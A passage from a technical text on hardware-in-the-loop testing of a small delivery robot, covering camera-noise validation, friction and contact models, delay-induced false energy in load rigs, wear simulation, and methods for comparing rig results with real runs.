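The best rule is to inject data at the earliest point in the chain that the question depends on. Testing whether the safety logic brakes for a person two metres ahead requires only an object list. Testing whether the 8-bit network steers as well as the 32-bit one requires processed images with the right noise. Testing whether images arrive late when the computer is busy requires raw data, because the delay depends on the driver and the link. Testing whether water on the lens confuses the robot requires a real camera. Injecting earlier than necessary costs more and adds the bench's own errors, while injecting later leaves out the part in question, as happened when the drone's sensor drivers were bypassed.

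Noise that looks right to a person may still affect the network differently from real noise, so the check should use the network's output. The builders can park the robot in front of a still scene, take 100 images and record the steering command for each. They then render the same view 100 times with simulated noise and record the commands again. If the commands vary by 0.8° with the real camera and by 0.3° on the rig, the simulated noise disturbs the network too little, even if the average command is the same. They should repeat the test at dusk and at night, since a noise model that works at noon may not work in the dark.

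A simulated camera can be checked without exact copies of moving scenes, which are hard to make. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) ran a traffic-cone detector on real and simulated images from a small vehicle. For each cone, they collected others in similar surroundings from both sets and compared how well the detector's boxes fitted. Comparing real images with other real images shows how much the result varies without simulation. If, for example, the average fit differs by 0.02 between two sets of real images and by 0.08 between real and simulated ones, the simulated camera accounts for most of the difference, and the builders should improve it before they trust a passed test.

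## Friction, contact and wear

A signal-level rig has no tyres, brakes or ground, so all the friction in its results comes from the plant model. The rendered images are set separately from the friction, so a rig can show the delivery robot's network a pavement covered in wet leaves while the simulated tyres grip as they would on dry paving.

### The friction laws and the robot's stop

Most plant models combine a few simple friction laws. Coulomb friction has a constant size while two surfaces slide, equal to the force pressing them together multiplied by a friction coefficient, μ. Viscous friction grows in proportion to speed, as in a greased bearing. Static friction holds a resting part in place until the push on it exceeds a threshold, which is usually higher than the friction once the part moves.

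Physics simulators typically use only Coulomb and viscous friction, according to *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024). Adding static friction gives this torque resisting a turning motor:

$$\tau = K_c + K_v|\omega| + K_s\, e^{-|\omega/\omega_s|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\omega$ is the motor's turning speed, $K_c$ is the Coulomb friction, $K_v$ sets the viscous friction and $K_s$ is the extra friction at rest. The exponential makes this extra friction fade as the speed rises past $\omega_s$, and $\alpha$ sets how abruptly it fades. Engineers call this fading the Stribeck effect.

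Coulomb's law is enough to estimate how far the delivery robot slides with its wheels locked. The friction force is $\mu m g$, where $m$ is the robot's mass and $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so the mass cancels out of the stopping distance:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The robot, moving at 3 m/s, stops in 0.66 m if the friction coefficient is 0.7, a plausible value for rubber on dry paving. If the coefficient is 0.3, as on wet leaves, it stops in 1.53 m.

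The brakes may be weaker than the tyres' grip. In the earlier examples they slow the robot at 6 m/s², which takes 600 newtons. On dry paving the tyres can supply 0.7 × 100 × 9.81 = 687 newtons, so the brakes limit the deceleration and the robot stops in 0.75 m. On the leaves the tyres can supply only 294 newtons, so stronger brakes would make no difference.

Tests on a signal-level rig can show how slippery a pavement the robot can cope with. Suppose the network detects obstacles 1.5 m away and the robot travels 0.6 m during its 0.2 s of latency. It then has 0.9 m left to stop in, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.51. A series of runs with the coefficient lowered in steps from 0.8 to 0.2 would find that limit overnight, and might also reveal failures that this calculation leaves out, such as sliding sideways in a bend. Finding out whether a particular wet pavement is above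 the limit requires tests on the pavement itself.

Static friction matters more for steering. Suppose the steering motor has 0.8 newton-metres of friction at rest and 0.5 when turning, and its controller applies 1 newton-metre for each degree of error. The wheels will not move until the error reaches 0.8°. If the axles are 0.5 m apart, wheels stuck 0.8° off centre turn the robot by 4.8° in one second at 3 m/s and take it about 13 cm to one side. When the motor starts to turn, friction drops and the excess torque can push the wheels past their target, so the robot weaves. A plant model with constant friction of 0.5 newton-metres would give a smaller error and no sudden drop in friction, and many plant models have no steering friction at all.

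### Contact in physics engines

Contact forces are harder to simulate than friction in a motor, because the engine has to decide at every time step which surfaces touch and how hard they push. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey, lists three physical laws that the result should obey:

- The Signorini condition: surfaces can't overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch.
- Coulomb's law: friction can't exceed μ times the pushing force.
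- The maximum dissipation principle: sliding friction removes energy as fast as it can, so it acts directly against the motion.

Engines usually relax at least one of these laws to simplify the calculation. The survey found that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a later survey about robot hands, groups Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART as engines that satisfy only the Signorini condition. Coulomb's law allows equally strong friction in every direction, which forms a cone on a graph. These engines replace the cone with a pyramid, so friction favours the directions of the pyramid's corners. If the corners point north, south, east and west and the delivery robot skids 30° away from north, the engine applies all the friction due south, and a sideways component equal to half the force pushes the robot off its path. If the robot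 skids exactly north-east, only 71% of the friction opposes it, and the 0.66 m stop becomes 0.93 m.

MuJoCo, another widely used engine, keeps the friction cone but relaxes the Signorini condition. A contact force acts on a sliding object while it is still slightly above the surface, at a height equal to the time step times μ times the sliding speed. With a 1 ms time step and μ = 0.7, a wheel skidding at 3 m/s would ride 2.1 mm above the pavement. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) also mentions non-physical effects in MuJoCo when objects slip.

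These errors hardly affect a robot that rolls without skidding, but they matter in an emergency stop, when a wheel scrapes along a kerb, or when a gripper holds a parcel. The time step needs particular care on a HIL rig because the simulation must run in real time, and the easiest way to speed up a slow engine is to take longer steps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an older comparison in which engines with too long a step were in effect simulating different physics and could no longer hold a grasped object.

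### What a real car, drone and walking robot did

In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in an empty car park. An add-on computer running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, carried out their steering and speed commands.

The steering wheel took a median of 4.0 s to reach 90% of a requested change when the car started from a standstill, and 1.9 s when it was already rolling. Ramabadran and colleagues explain that openpilot does not steer below 0.30 m/s, so the command has no effect until the car rolls. The delay could be mistaken for friction, because a stationary tyre has to scrub against the ground as it turns. If a builder raised the tyre friction in a plant model until the simulated steering also took 4.0 s, the model would match the measurement for the wrong reason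 and would be wrong again after the next software update. A rig that ran openpilot itself would reproduce the delay, but only if the simulated car took as long to start rolling as the real one.

The Corolla must overcome a threshold like static friction to start moving. While it stands still, its acceleration command climbs steadily at a rate that depends on the requested acceleration. The car moves only when the command passes a breakaway value, which was about 0.52 m/s² on flat pavement and 1.56 m/s² in one run. By the formula in *DrivingBench*, a request for 1 m/s² takes about 1.1 s to pass the lower value and 3.3 s to pass the higher one. The command that builds up during the wait then carries the car past its target speed. The first command from rest had a target of 0.8 to 1.5 m/s and produced 1.6 to 2.4 m/s. A plant model in which the car moves as soon as the command rises above zero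 would miss most of this overshoot.

The Corolla also steered differently depending on how it was moving. Ramabadran and colleagues told the AI models that a 90° turn at full steering would take about 60 s at 1 m/s, based on a calibration run that began at rest. In the trials the turning radius was about 16 m, which implies that the turn would take about 25 s at that speed. With an earlier controller, the car at 0.6 m/s needed about 22.5 m to reach its full left turn and 12 m to reach its full right turn. A plant model fitted to one run from rest, or to right turns only, would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

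A wrong motor model can be hard to notice. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues trained a small network in simulation to fly a 1.2 kg drone by commanding its four motors directly. The real drone's position and speed largely matched the simulation, but its motor commands differed noticeably more. Hegre and colleagues believe the cause was a poor estimate of the motors' time constant, the time a motor takes to cover about 63% of a change in speed. They had also assumed that the motors speed up and slow down equally fast. They did not test this explanation, but recommend measuring the time constant on a test bench.

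Suppose a plant model gives a motor a time constant of 40 ms and the real one has 60 ms. After 20 ms, the simulated motor has completed 39% of a commanded change and the real one only 28%. Feedback lets the network correct the shortfall by commanding more, so the flight path can look right while the motors work much harder than they did in simulation. On the delivery robot, this could overheat a steering motor, and no one could predict that from a plot of the robot's path.

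Feedback cannot correct for torque beyond what the motor can produce. In *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a four-legged robot often sank to the floor or failed to lift its feet under a controller that worked in simulation. The simulated motors produced torque in proportion to current, while the real motors' torque levelled off at high currents. Tan and colleagues replaced the linear relation between current and torque with a piecewise linear one and added the robot's measured delays to the simulation.

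They then trained three groups of 100 controllers. One group trained in the original simulator, one in the original simulator with random pushes to make the controllers more robust, and one in the improved simulator with the same pushes. They ran the best three controllers from each group on the real robot and repeated each run three times. All nine did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did about as well on the robot. All nine would have passed on a rig that used the original motor model as its plant model.

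### Load rigs

A load rig removes some of this guesswork because the friction in its bearings, between its gear teeth and under its brake pads is real, including any static friction and any change as the parts warm up. The plant model still simulates the tyre's grip.

The load machine also adds its own rotational inertia. Suppose the delivery robot brakes with 600 newtons on wet leaves that supply only 294. The excess 306 newtons act on wheels with a radius of 10 cm, producing about 31 newton-metres of torque that slows them. If the wheels and motors together have a rotational inertia of 0.05 kg·m², they lock in about 50 ms. Connecting a load machine with the same inertia doubles that to about 100 ms, unless its controller compensates. Software that detects locking wheels would then have twice as long to react on the rig as on the pavement.

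Which parts a bench tests depends on where it applies the load. *Experimental Validation of Multi-fidelity Models for Prognostics of Electromechanical Actuators* (Baldo, Berri and colleagues, 2022) describes a bench for the kind of electric actuator that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. An industrial motor drives a gearbox that reduces its speed by a factor of 124. A disc brake with a force sensor imitates the external load and the extra friction of worn parts. Baldo and colleagues connected the brake to the motor's shaft instead of the gearbox's output to avoid overstressing the gearbox, which they had 3D-printed in plastic, so the brake loads the motor but not the gear teeth. The bench can therefore show how the motor responds to friction, but it reveals little about friction or wear inside a loaded gearbox.

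### How rig delay adds energy

Delay in the rig makes the robot react late. It does more harm on a load rig than on a signal-level rig, because on a load rig it can also add energy that the real system would not have.

To test the delivery robot's rubber bumper, the builders could mount the real bumper on an actuator that presses it against a wall. A sensor measures the force as the rubber compresses, and the workstation calculates how a simulated 100 kg robot would move under that force. The actuator then moves the bumper to the calculated position.

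Let $x$ be the calculated position, measured from first contact, and $k$ the bumper's stiffness. The actuator reaches each position a time $T$ late, so the real bumper is compressed by the amount that the simulated robot had reached $T$ seconds earlier:

$$m\ddot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-T)$$

For a short delay, the earlier position is roughly the present position minus the distance covered since, or $x(t) - T\dot{x}(t)$. Substituting this gives

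$$m\ddot{x} - kT\,\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

The delay adds a term $-kT\dot{x}$, which puts energy in, whereas a real damper, such as the oil in a shock absorber, would add $+b\dot{x}$, which takes energy out. On the way into the wall, the bumper lags behind the simulated robot, so it is compressed too little and pushes back too weakly. On the way out, the same lag leaves it compressed too much, so it pushes too hard.

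Take a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a delay of 10 ms. The false damping is −10,000 × 0.01 = −100 N·s/m. Engineers usually express damping as a ratio, in which 0 means that a spring bounces for ever and 1 means that it settles without bouncing:

$$\zeta = \frac{-kT}{2\sqrt{km}} = \frac{-100}{2\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 100}} = -0.05$$

The rebound speed divided by the impact speed is $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$, which comes to $e^{0.157} = 1.17$, so the robot leaves the wall 17% faster than it arrived. If it arrives at 0.5 m/s with 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, it leaves with about 17 joules.

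A rebound faster than the impact is easy to spot, but the error can be less obvious when the rig's real parts have some damping of their own. If the bumper's rubber provides 150 N·s/m of damping, the real robot bounces back at 79% of its impact speed. On the rig, the delay cancels 100 N·s/m of that damping, and the robot bounces back at 92%. This result is physically plausible, so the builders may spend weeks on a bouncing problem that the product does not have.

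The formula works only when the delay is short compared with the impact. The bumper's impact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, or 0.31 s, about thirty times the delay. If a bare steel corner hit the wall instead, with a contact stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre, the impact would last 31 ms and the delay would be a third of that.

Engineers who test structures have the same problem when they connect a real part to a simulation of the rest of the structure. *A novel real-time aeroelastic hybrid simulation system* (2025), which covers wind-tunnel tests of this kind, credits Horiuchi and colleagues (1999) with the observation that the delay acts as negative damping.

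### The satellite-docking rig

The clearest measurements of this effect come from a rig at the German Aerospace Center that imitates two satellites docking. Two industrial robots hold the docking parts, a force sensor measures the contact force, and a computer calculates how the satellites would move in space. In *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (Zebenay, Boge and colleagues, 2018), one robot pushed a sprung probe into a metal sheet at about 20 mm/s. The simulated satellite's mass was 63.2 kg, the spring's stiffness was about 1,066 N/m, and the robots reached each commanded position 16 ms late.

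Zebenay and colleagues then added virtual damping, an extra force that the software calculates from the speed and feeds to the simulated satellite along with the measured force. They raised it in steps:

| Virtual damping (N·s/m) | Rebound speed ÷ impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 to 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| 70 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| 90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.71 |

With no virtual damping, the satellite bounced off faster than it arrived in all four runs. It neither gained nor lost energy when the virtual damping was 30 to 40 N·s/m. In the formula above, the false damping does not depend on the mass, and a few runs with simulated masses of 5 kg and 500 kg are consistent with this. The 5 kg satellite gained speed at 30 N·s/m and lost it at 50, while the 500 kg satellite gained speed at 20 and lost it at 90.

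Zebenay and colleagues report good agreement with their theory, but the size of the effect does not fit a 16 ms delay. That delay gives a false damping of 1,066 × 0.016 = 17 N·s/m, about half the damping needed in the tests. The likely reason is a further 16 ms delay between the robot's actual position and the measured one, reported in a companion paper on the same rig, *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (Zebenay, Boge and Choukroun, 2018). A total delay of 32 ms gives 34 N·s/m, within the observed range, and predicts a rebound 23% faster than the impact, close to the results of three of the four undamped runs. A builder who measures only how late the actuator moves may therefore correct for only half the delay. It is safer to measure the whole loop, from a change in the command to the moment the simulation receives the resulting force.

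The team also compared the rig with a real collision. At Tohoku University in Japan, a 63.2 kg body floated almost without friction on a cushion of air and collided with another body through a spring. The two separated at 75% of their approach speed. The spring's damping was about 47.5 N·s/m, but the docking rig needed 90 N·s/m of virtual damping to produce the same rebound. The paper gives the difference as 52.5 N·s/m, though its figures differ by 42.5. The largest force was 5.0 newtons on the air table and 4.6 on the rig, and the forces followed similar curves. The rig's robots also paused for about a tenth of a second when they reversed direction, which the floating bodies did not do.

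This is good evidence that virtual damping can cancel the false energy, but it comes from a single collision, in which one adjustable number reproduced a known rebound. For a docking that nobody has carried out, the builder has to work out the extra damping from the measured delay and stiffness, then check it against a simple collision with a known result.

### Remedies for the delay

Besides using virtual damping, the docking team put a spring device between the robot and the docking probe to make each contact last longer. The robots are so stiff that a direct contact between them would be over before the rig could respond, which could damage the equipment. According to Zebenay and colleagues, the device makes positioning somewhat less accurate. It also keeps the real parts from meeting as hard as they would in orbit, so the test can't show whether a hard contact would dent the probe or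 make it slip.

The other remedy is an energy monitor. Every 4 ms the rig multiplies force by the commanded speed and by the measured speed, and adds the difference to a running total. A positive total means the rig is creating energy. In the undamped test the total reached about 6 millijoules, compared with the 14 the satellite had on arrival. In a three-dimensional test with two simulated 3,000 kg satellites, the monitor detected energy building up in rotation about one axis, and damping on that axis removed it. The monitor needs no model of the contact and can stop a test before anything breaks, but it detects false energy only after it appears. Its designers suggest letting it adjust the virtual damping during the test.

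A test system can also predict the missing force. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Smith predictor compensation and fuzzy incremental control*, separate the delay of the force sensor from the slow response of the robot. A Smith predictor uses a model of the delayed equipment to estimate what the force would be without the delay. The wind-tunnel system mentioned above uses a filter that keeps updating its estimates during the test. In numerical tests, its results stayed close to the correct ones with delays of up to 0.1 s. However, prediction needs a model of the contact. If the delivery robot's real bumper stiffens suddenly when the rubber bottoms out, the predictor will be wrong at the moment the builders most want to see.

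The simplest fix for the delivery robot is a softer or slower test. Halving either the stiffness or the delay halves the false damping. If neither is possible, the builders can leave the bumper out of the closed loop, measure its force curve by pressing it slowly and then quickly, and put the curve into the plant model. This avoids the false energy, but the test no longer shows how the real bumper behaves in a full collision.

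### Why a simulation does not wear out

Friction also changes the machine over time. The usual starting point for estimating wear is Archard's law, which dates from the 1950s:

$$V = \frac{K F s}{H}$$

$V$ is the volume of material that rubs off, $F$ is the force pressing the surfaces together, $s$ is the distance they slide and $H$ is the hardness of the softer surface. $K$ is a number that engineers measure for each pair of materials.

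If the delivery robot's brakes do all the stopping, each stop from 3 m/s turns 450 joules into heat. With a pad friction coefficient of 0.4, normal force times sliding distance is 450 / 0.4 = 1,125 newton-metres. At a plausible $K/H$ of 0.00004 mm³ per newton-metre, each stop removes 0.045 mm³. One stop a minute for 5,000 service hours makes 300,000 stops, which remove 13,500 mm³. Over a pad area of 4,000 mm², the wear is 3.4 mm deep, most of a 5 mm pad.

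A simulation includes none of these effects unless someone models them. The plant model's state contains the robot's position, heading and speed, but the friction coefficients are constants, so simulated stops would not get longer or shorter even if a signal-level rig ran for a year.

Archard's law is easy to add to the plant model, because pad thickness can be a state variable that decreases with each stop. But the law predicts only how much material wears away, not how the wear changes braking, which is what the network responds to. A pad that has lost 3 mm may brake as well as a new one, or it may brake less well because the spring behind it presses less hard. The builder therefore also needs a rule relating pad thickness to braking force, and finding it requires measurements on worn brakes.

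Running a load rig until the parts wear out takes too long for most projects. The rig works in real time, so 5,000 service hours take 208 days on one rig running continuously. Ten rigs would accumulate 5,000 hours in 21 days, but each set of parts would then be only 500 hours old. The extra rigs are still useful for measuring how much new parts differ from one another.

### Substitutes for an old robot

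Builders can take a worn motor, brake or steering gearbox from a used robot and mount it on the load rig. Such parts have real wear, including rust, dried grease and damage that nobody thought to model. But a new product has no old parts, and an earlier product's parts may wear differently. The available parts also tend to be the ones that aged well, because those that failed completely have often been thrown away. Parts wear to fit each other, so an old brake pad pressed against a new disc touches it only in places and may brake worse than it did in the robot.

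The builder can change the plant model's parameters to represent an old machine and test it on a signal-level rig overnight. If the pads press 25% less hard, the brakes supply 450 newtons, and the robot's stopping distance on dry paving rises from 0.75 m to 1.0 m. After detecting an obstacle at 1.5 m, the robot has only 0.9 m left to brake, so it now hits the obstacle. On wet leaves the worn brakes make no difference, because the tyres slide at 294 newtons either way. A team that tested only the slipperiest surface, thinking it the worst case, would miss the effect of the worn brakes.

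The weakness of this method is that the rig reproduces only the wear its builder thought to include. When gear teeth wear, for example, the motor has to turn through a small gap, called backlash, before the output moves. Baldo and colleagues modelled this in their simulated actuator with a simple rule that the output stays still until the motor has crossed the gap. They then set real gaps on their bench by moving two gears apart with a micrometer. The model matched the bench well in slow back-and-forth motion, including the pauses at each reversal, but not during sudden changes, which occur when the delivery robot swerves.

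The bench's artificial gap sat between the gearbox's output and a lightweight sensor wheel, with almost nothing heavy beyond it. Baldo and colleagues state that their rule gives acceptable results only in that case. In a worn steering gearbox, by contrast, the gap lies between the motor and the wheels, which can swing freely across it and strike the other side. The published comparisons also used no load.

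A range of parameter values represents worn parts more reliably than a single guess. Tan and colleagues trained controllers with motor strength varying between 80% and 120%, partly because motors weaken with wear, and with friction between 0.5 and 1.25, the typical range for their robot's rubber feet on carpet. In simulation, these controllers' performance varied less when the robot's properties changed, but was worse on average. A tester can run a finished network across the same kind of range to find the point at which it fails.

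Some teams also use simulated faults to train a model to recognise them. *Training of Machine Learning Models with Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* (2024), a patent application, describes a rig that puts a fault into the simulated machine, feeds the resulting sensor data to a test controller and labels the controller's output with the fault's name. The rig can produce as many labelled examples as needed. But if the simulated fault leaves out the rattle of a real worn gear, the model cannot learn to recognise that rattle, and a test on the same rig will not reveal the problem.

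Accelerated life tests use a load rig to age parts faster than normal use does, either by raising the load or by cutting idle time. By Archard's law, doubling the force should give the same wear in half the sliding distance, so 208 days would become 104. This holds only while $K$ stays constant. Above a certain load or temperature, surfaces can start to tear or melt instead of wearing away slowly, and the test then produces a kind of damage the robot would not suffer in normal use.

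Shortening the idle time between stops speeds up a wear test, but it also makes the pads hotter, and hot pads wear differently from cool ones. The robot's 300,000 stops last half a second each, so they contain only about 42 hours of braking. A rig that made one stop every ten seconds would finish them in 35 days. But the pads would then absorb 450 joules every ten seconds instead of every minute, an average of 45 watts instead of 7.5. A fan can help if someone has measured how warm the pads get in service.

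Neither method speeds up ageing that depends on elapsed time. Rubber tyres harden, grease dries and road salt corrodes connectors whether or not the robot moves. Five weeks of continuous braking will wear the pads but leave the disc free of rust, while a robot that has worked through two winters has worn pads and a rusty disc.

The three substitutes work best in sequence. Testing with degraded parameters takes little effort, so it can come first and show which kinds of wear matter. In the example above, the robot fails on dry paving once its brakes lose more than 17% of their force, because it then needs more than 0.9 m to stop. The builders can then run an accelerated test on the brakes alone to estimate when that loss might occur. After the first few robots have run for 500 hours, the builders can remove their brakes, measure the force, and compare it with that of the rig's brakes after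 the same number of stops. If the robots' brakes have lost more, the accelerated test was too gentle, and the builders should shorten the service interval before any robot reaches 5,000 hours.

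## Checking the rig against real runs

The delivery robot's rig depends on many numbers that its builders measured, looked up or guessed, such as the brake force, the tyres' grip, the camera's noise and the steering motor's delay. Any of them may be wrong, and so may the equations that use them. To find out, the builders have to run the same tests on the rig and on the real robot and compare the results.

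Engineers first run matched tests on the rig and the real robot. They then replay the real robot's commands through the plant model to check the mechanics alone, and compare the rig's sensor data with the robot's at the same positions. Finally, they compare which tests passed and failed on each. These results matter most, but when they disagree, the other comparisons show where to look for the cause.

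### Setting up matched runs

A matched run is a test run both on the rig and in reality with the same software, route, obstacles, starting point and rule for passing. The real run should come first, because it is easy to copy a measured starting position into a simulator and hard to place a 100 kg robot in an exact position. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, compared a one-tenth-scale car with a matched simulation. They placed the real car by hand, and its starting heading had a standard deviation of 1.7°. A heading error of that size would put the delivery robot 9 cm to one side after 3 m.

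The builders also need to know where the real robot went. Indoors, motion-capture cameras are accurate enough. In the 2025 experiment with a model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues checked their cameras by measuring a known distance of 240 mm, and the average error was 0.4 mm. Outdoors, the builders have to combine several sensors. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a real shuttle bus that drove the same manoeuvres on a proving ground and on a test bench. Its position was estimated from wheel speeds, steering angle, satellite positioning and a motion sensor. If such an estimate is 10 cm out, the comparison can't detect a 5 cm error in the rig.

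Each real test needs several repeats, because real runs vary much more than simulated ones. Saeed and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from its planned path with one combination of path planner and steering controller. The standard deviation of this distance was less than 0.1 mm over five simulated runs and 33 mm over five real runs.

Using two different pass rules can produce different results even if the simulator is perfect. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, simulated 1,152 J-turns, in which a car reverses, spins through 180° and drives away forwards. Their own pass rule and the test software's built-in score gave different results on 191 trials. In 73 of these, the results differed only because the software counted collisions it had flagged while resetting the scene.

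Agreement between a rig and another simulation does not show that either matches reality. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), a car learning to drift first held a drift on the tenth lap both on a HIL bench and in a desktop simulation. The two used the same plant model, so the agreement suggests that the bench's communication and timing did little harm, but an error in the tyre model would have affected both equally.

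### Replaying the commands

In a closed-loop run, the network keeps correcting the robot's course, which can hide errors in the plant model. To avoid this, the builders record every steering, motor and brake command from a real run, start the simulated robot in the same state, and replay the commands with the same timing. The network and camera aren't used in the replay, so any difference in motion comes from the plant model or from a badly measured starting state.

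Suppose the network commands 5° of steering, but friction stops the real wheels at 4.5°. With axles 0.5 m apart, the simulated robot turns on a radius of 5.7 m and the real one on 6.4 m. At 3 m/s, the two robots are 7 cm apart sideways after one second and 24 cm apart after two. Nothing corrects the gap, so it keeps growing. Replays work best when they run for a few seconds at a time and restart from the recorded state.

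Lambertenghi and colleagues compared their model car with its simulated copy in this way, repeating each test five times. The table shows the average errors of the simulation and of the vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) runs.

| Quantity | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at constant throttle | 2.87 m | 0.87 m too long | 0.01 m too short |
| Turning radius, left | 1.79 m | 0.81 m too small | Under 0.01 m off |
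| Turning radius, right | 1.14 m | 0.16 m too small | Under 0.01 m off |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.02 m too short | 0.05 m too long |

The ViL errors are mostly tiny because the same car drove in both cases, so the comparison measures little more than how consistently the car drives. Only the braking error is larger than in simulation. The car approached at about 0.43 m/s, so it covers 5 cm in 0.12 s, and a brake command that late would explain the error. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The same delay would add 35 cm to the delivery robot's stopping distance.

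The simulated car steered far worse to the left than to the right. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that it was calibrated on right turns. A modeller who calibrated on turns in only one direction would have made the same mistake with the Corolla, which steers unevenly. In the throttle results, the simulated car's average speed is given as 0.43 m/s too low, yet it covered more ground than the real car in the same three seconds. These figures conflict unless they cover different periods.

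A single number for each run can hide when an error occurred, so engineers also compare whole curves. *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) uses the ISO/TS 18571 standard to rate a simulated car against 16 field tests. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and combines four parts, which measure whether the simulated curve stays within a band around the measured one and how closely the two match in timing, size and slope. Engineers can use the separate parts to diagnose errors. If the robot's simulated braking curve has the right size but starts 50 ms early, the plant model lacks a delay. If it starts on time but is too large, the simulated brakes are too strong. Noise in the real sensors makes the measured slope fluctuate, which lowers the rating even if the model is right.

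Some mechanical errors do not show up in the robot's path. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, it turned through 179° and 171°, against an average of 182° in the successful simulated trials. But the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 17.0 m/s², against 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² for the real one, and it leaned only 0.25°, against 2.6° and 1.9°. The real car was much slower, which explains part of the difference in acceleration but not why the simulated car leaned less while cornering harder. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They noticed the mismatch only because they had measured more than the heading.

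### Comparing sensor data at the same poses

To check the simulated camera, the builders record the real camera's pose (its position and direction) with every image, move the simulated camera to the same poses, and compare the pictures. Elmquist and colleagues did this for the traffic-cone images mentioned earlier. They tracked their vehicle and measured the cones' positions with motion capture, then moved a simulated camera along the recorded path.

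Small errors in the camera's pose can look like errors in the camera model. Elmquist and colleagues tested this by copying a simulated data set and changing only the camera's pose, by about 1 cm and 1°. Their camera spread 1,280 pixels over an 80° view, so a 1° error shifts the image by about 16 pixels. When they compared their cone detector's accuracy one cone at a time, the nearly identical data sets seemed to differ noticeably. The difference was smaller when they compared the spread of results over groups of similar cones, so that method is safer.

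Lambertenghi and colleagues compared 800 camera images and 800 depth scans from each set-up with real ones. One of their measures was structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. Fully simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The high mixed-reality score is expected because most of each picture came from the real camera. The average depth error was 11 cm with the simulated sensor and 4 cm in mixed reality.

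Whether a given score is good enough depends on the network. Elmquist and colleagues used the same renderer to test two cone detectors, one trained on real images and the other on simulated images. The first did almost equally well on both kinds of image, so testing it in simulation gave a nearly accurate measure of its real performance. The second detector's real results matched its simulated results much less closely. The delivery robot's builders therefore have to run this check with the robot's own network, and repeat it if they change the network.

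### Measuring paths and verdicts

A common measure of how far apart two paths are is the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end:

$$F(A,B) = \min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\ \max_{t}\ \lVert A(\alpha(t)) - B(\beta(t)) \rVert$$

$A$ and $B$ are the paths, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the person and the dog progress along them. The largest gap determines the Fréchet distance. If the real and simulated robots stay within 5 cm of each other for 100 m, except where one swings 60 cm wider around a bin, the Fréchet distance is about 60 cm, although the average gap is only a few centimetres.

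The measure ignores speed, so builders need a separate one for it, such as the root-mean-square speed error (the square root of the average squared difference in speed). In Saeed and colleagues' benchmark, one combination of planner and controller strayed from its planned path by similar distances in simulation (4.8 cm) and on the real car (5.7 cm). But the simulated car took 55 seconds to finish the route and the real one took 16, mainly because the real car's throttle had no speed feedback and the car drove faster than commanded. All 60 runs in the benchmark reached the goal, so the verdicts also agreed.

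Nor does a small path error guarantee the right verdict. If the simulated robot clears a bollard by 4 cm and the real one drives 5 cm closer to it, the real robot hits the bollard. On an open pavement, a path error of 40 cm might change nothing. The builders therefore have to count the verdicts themselves. Suppose they run 40 scenarios in both places:

| | Real robot passes | Real robot fails |
|---|---|---|
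| Rig passes | 30 | 4 |
| Rig fails | 2 | 4 |

The rig and the real runs gave the same verdict in 34 of 40 scenarios, or 85%. A useless rig that passed everything would agree in 32, or 80%. More importantly, the rig missed four of the eight real failures. Adding 60 easy scenarios that pass in both places would raise the agreement to 94%, but the rig would still miss half the failures. In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the whole table and reporting routine scenarios separately from those close to the limit.

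A rig used only to choose the better of two networks has to rank them correctly but doesn't have to predict their scores. Rank correlation measures this agreement, and ranges from 1 if the rig and the real runs give the same order to −1 if the order is reversed. Saeed and colleagues tested six combinations of three controllers and two planners, and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 for their main measures. These high values came mostly from large differences between the controllers. Changing the planner altered the roughness of the steering commands by at most 0.03 rad/s² in simulation but by 0.14 to 0.84 rad/s² on the real car, so someone using the simulation to choose a planner would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

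Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, call it a "performance flip" when the best system in simulation does worse than other systems on hardware. Saeed and colleagues cite a model-car racing study by Kong and colleagues in which the simplest controller won on the real car but not in simulation. They blamed computing delays in the more complex controllers. A HIL rig that ran the controllers on the car's own computer might have revealed this before the car ran on a track.

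### One small car in four set-ups

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) compared test verdicts directly, using two driving systems they built for the model car. In the end-to-end system, a neural network trained on 50 laps of real driving turned camera images into driving commands. The modular system found obstacles in depth-sensor data, planned a path around them and followed it.

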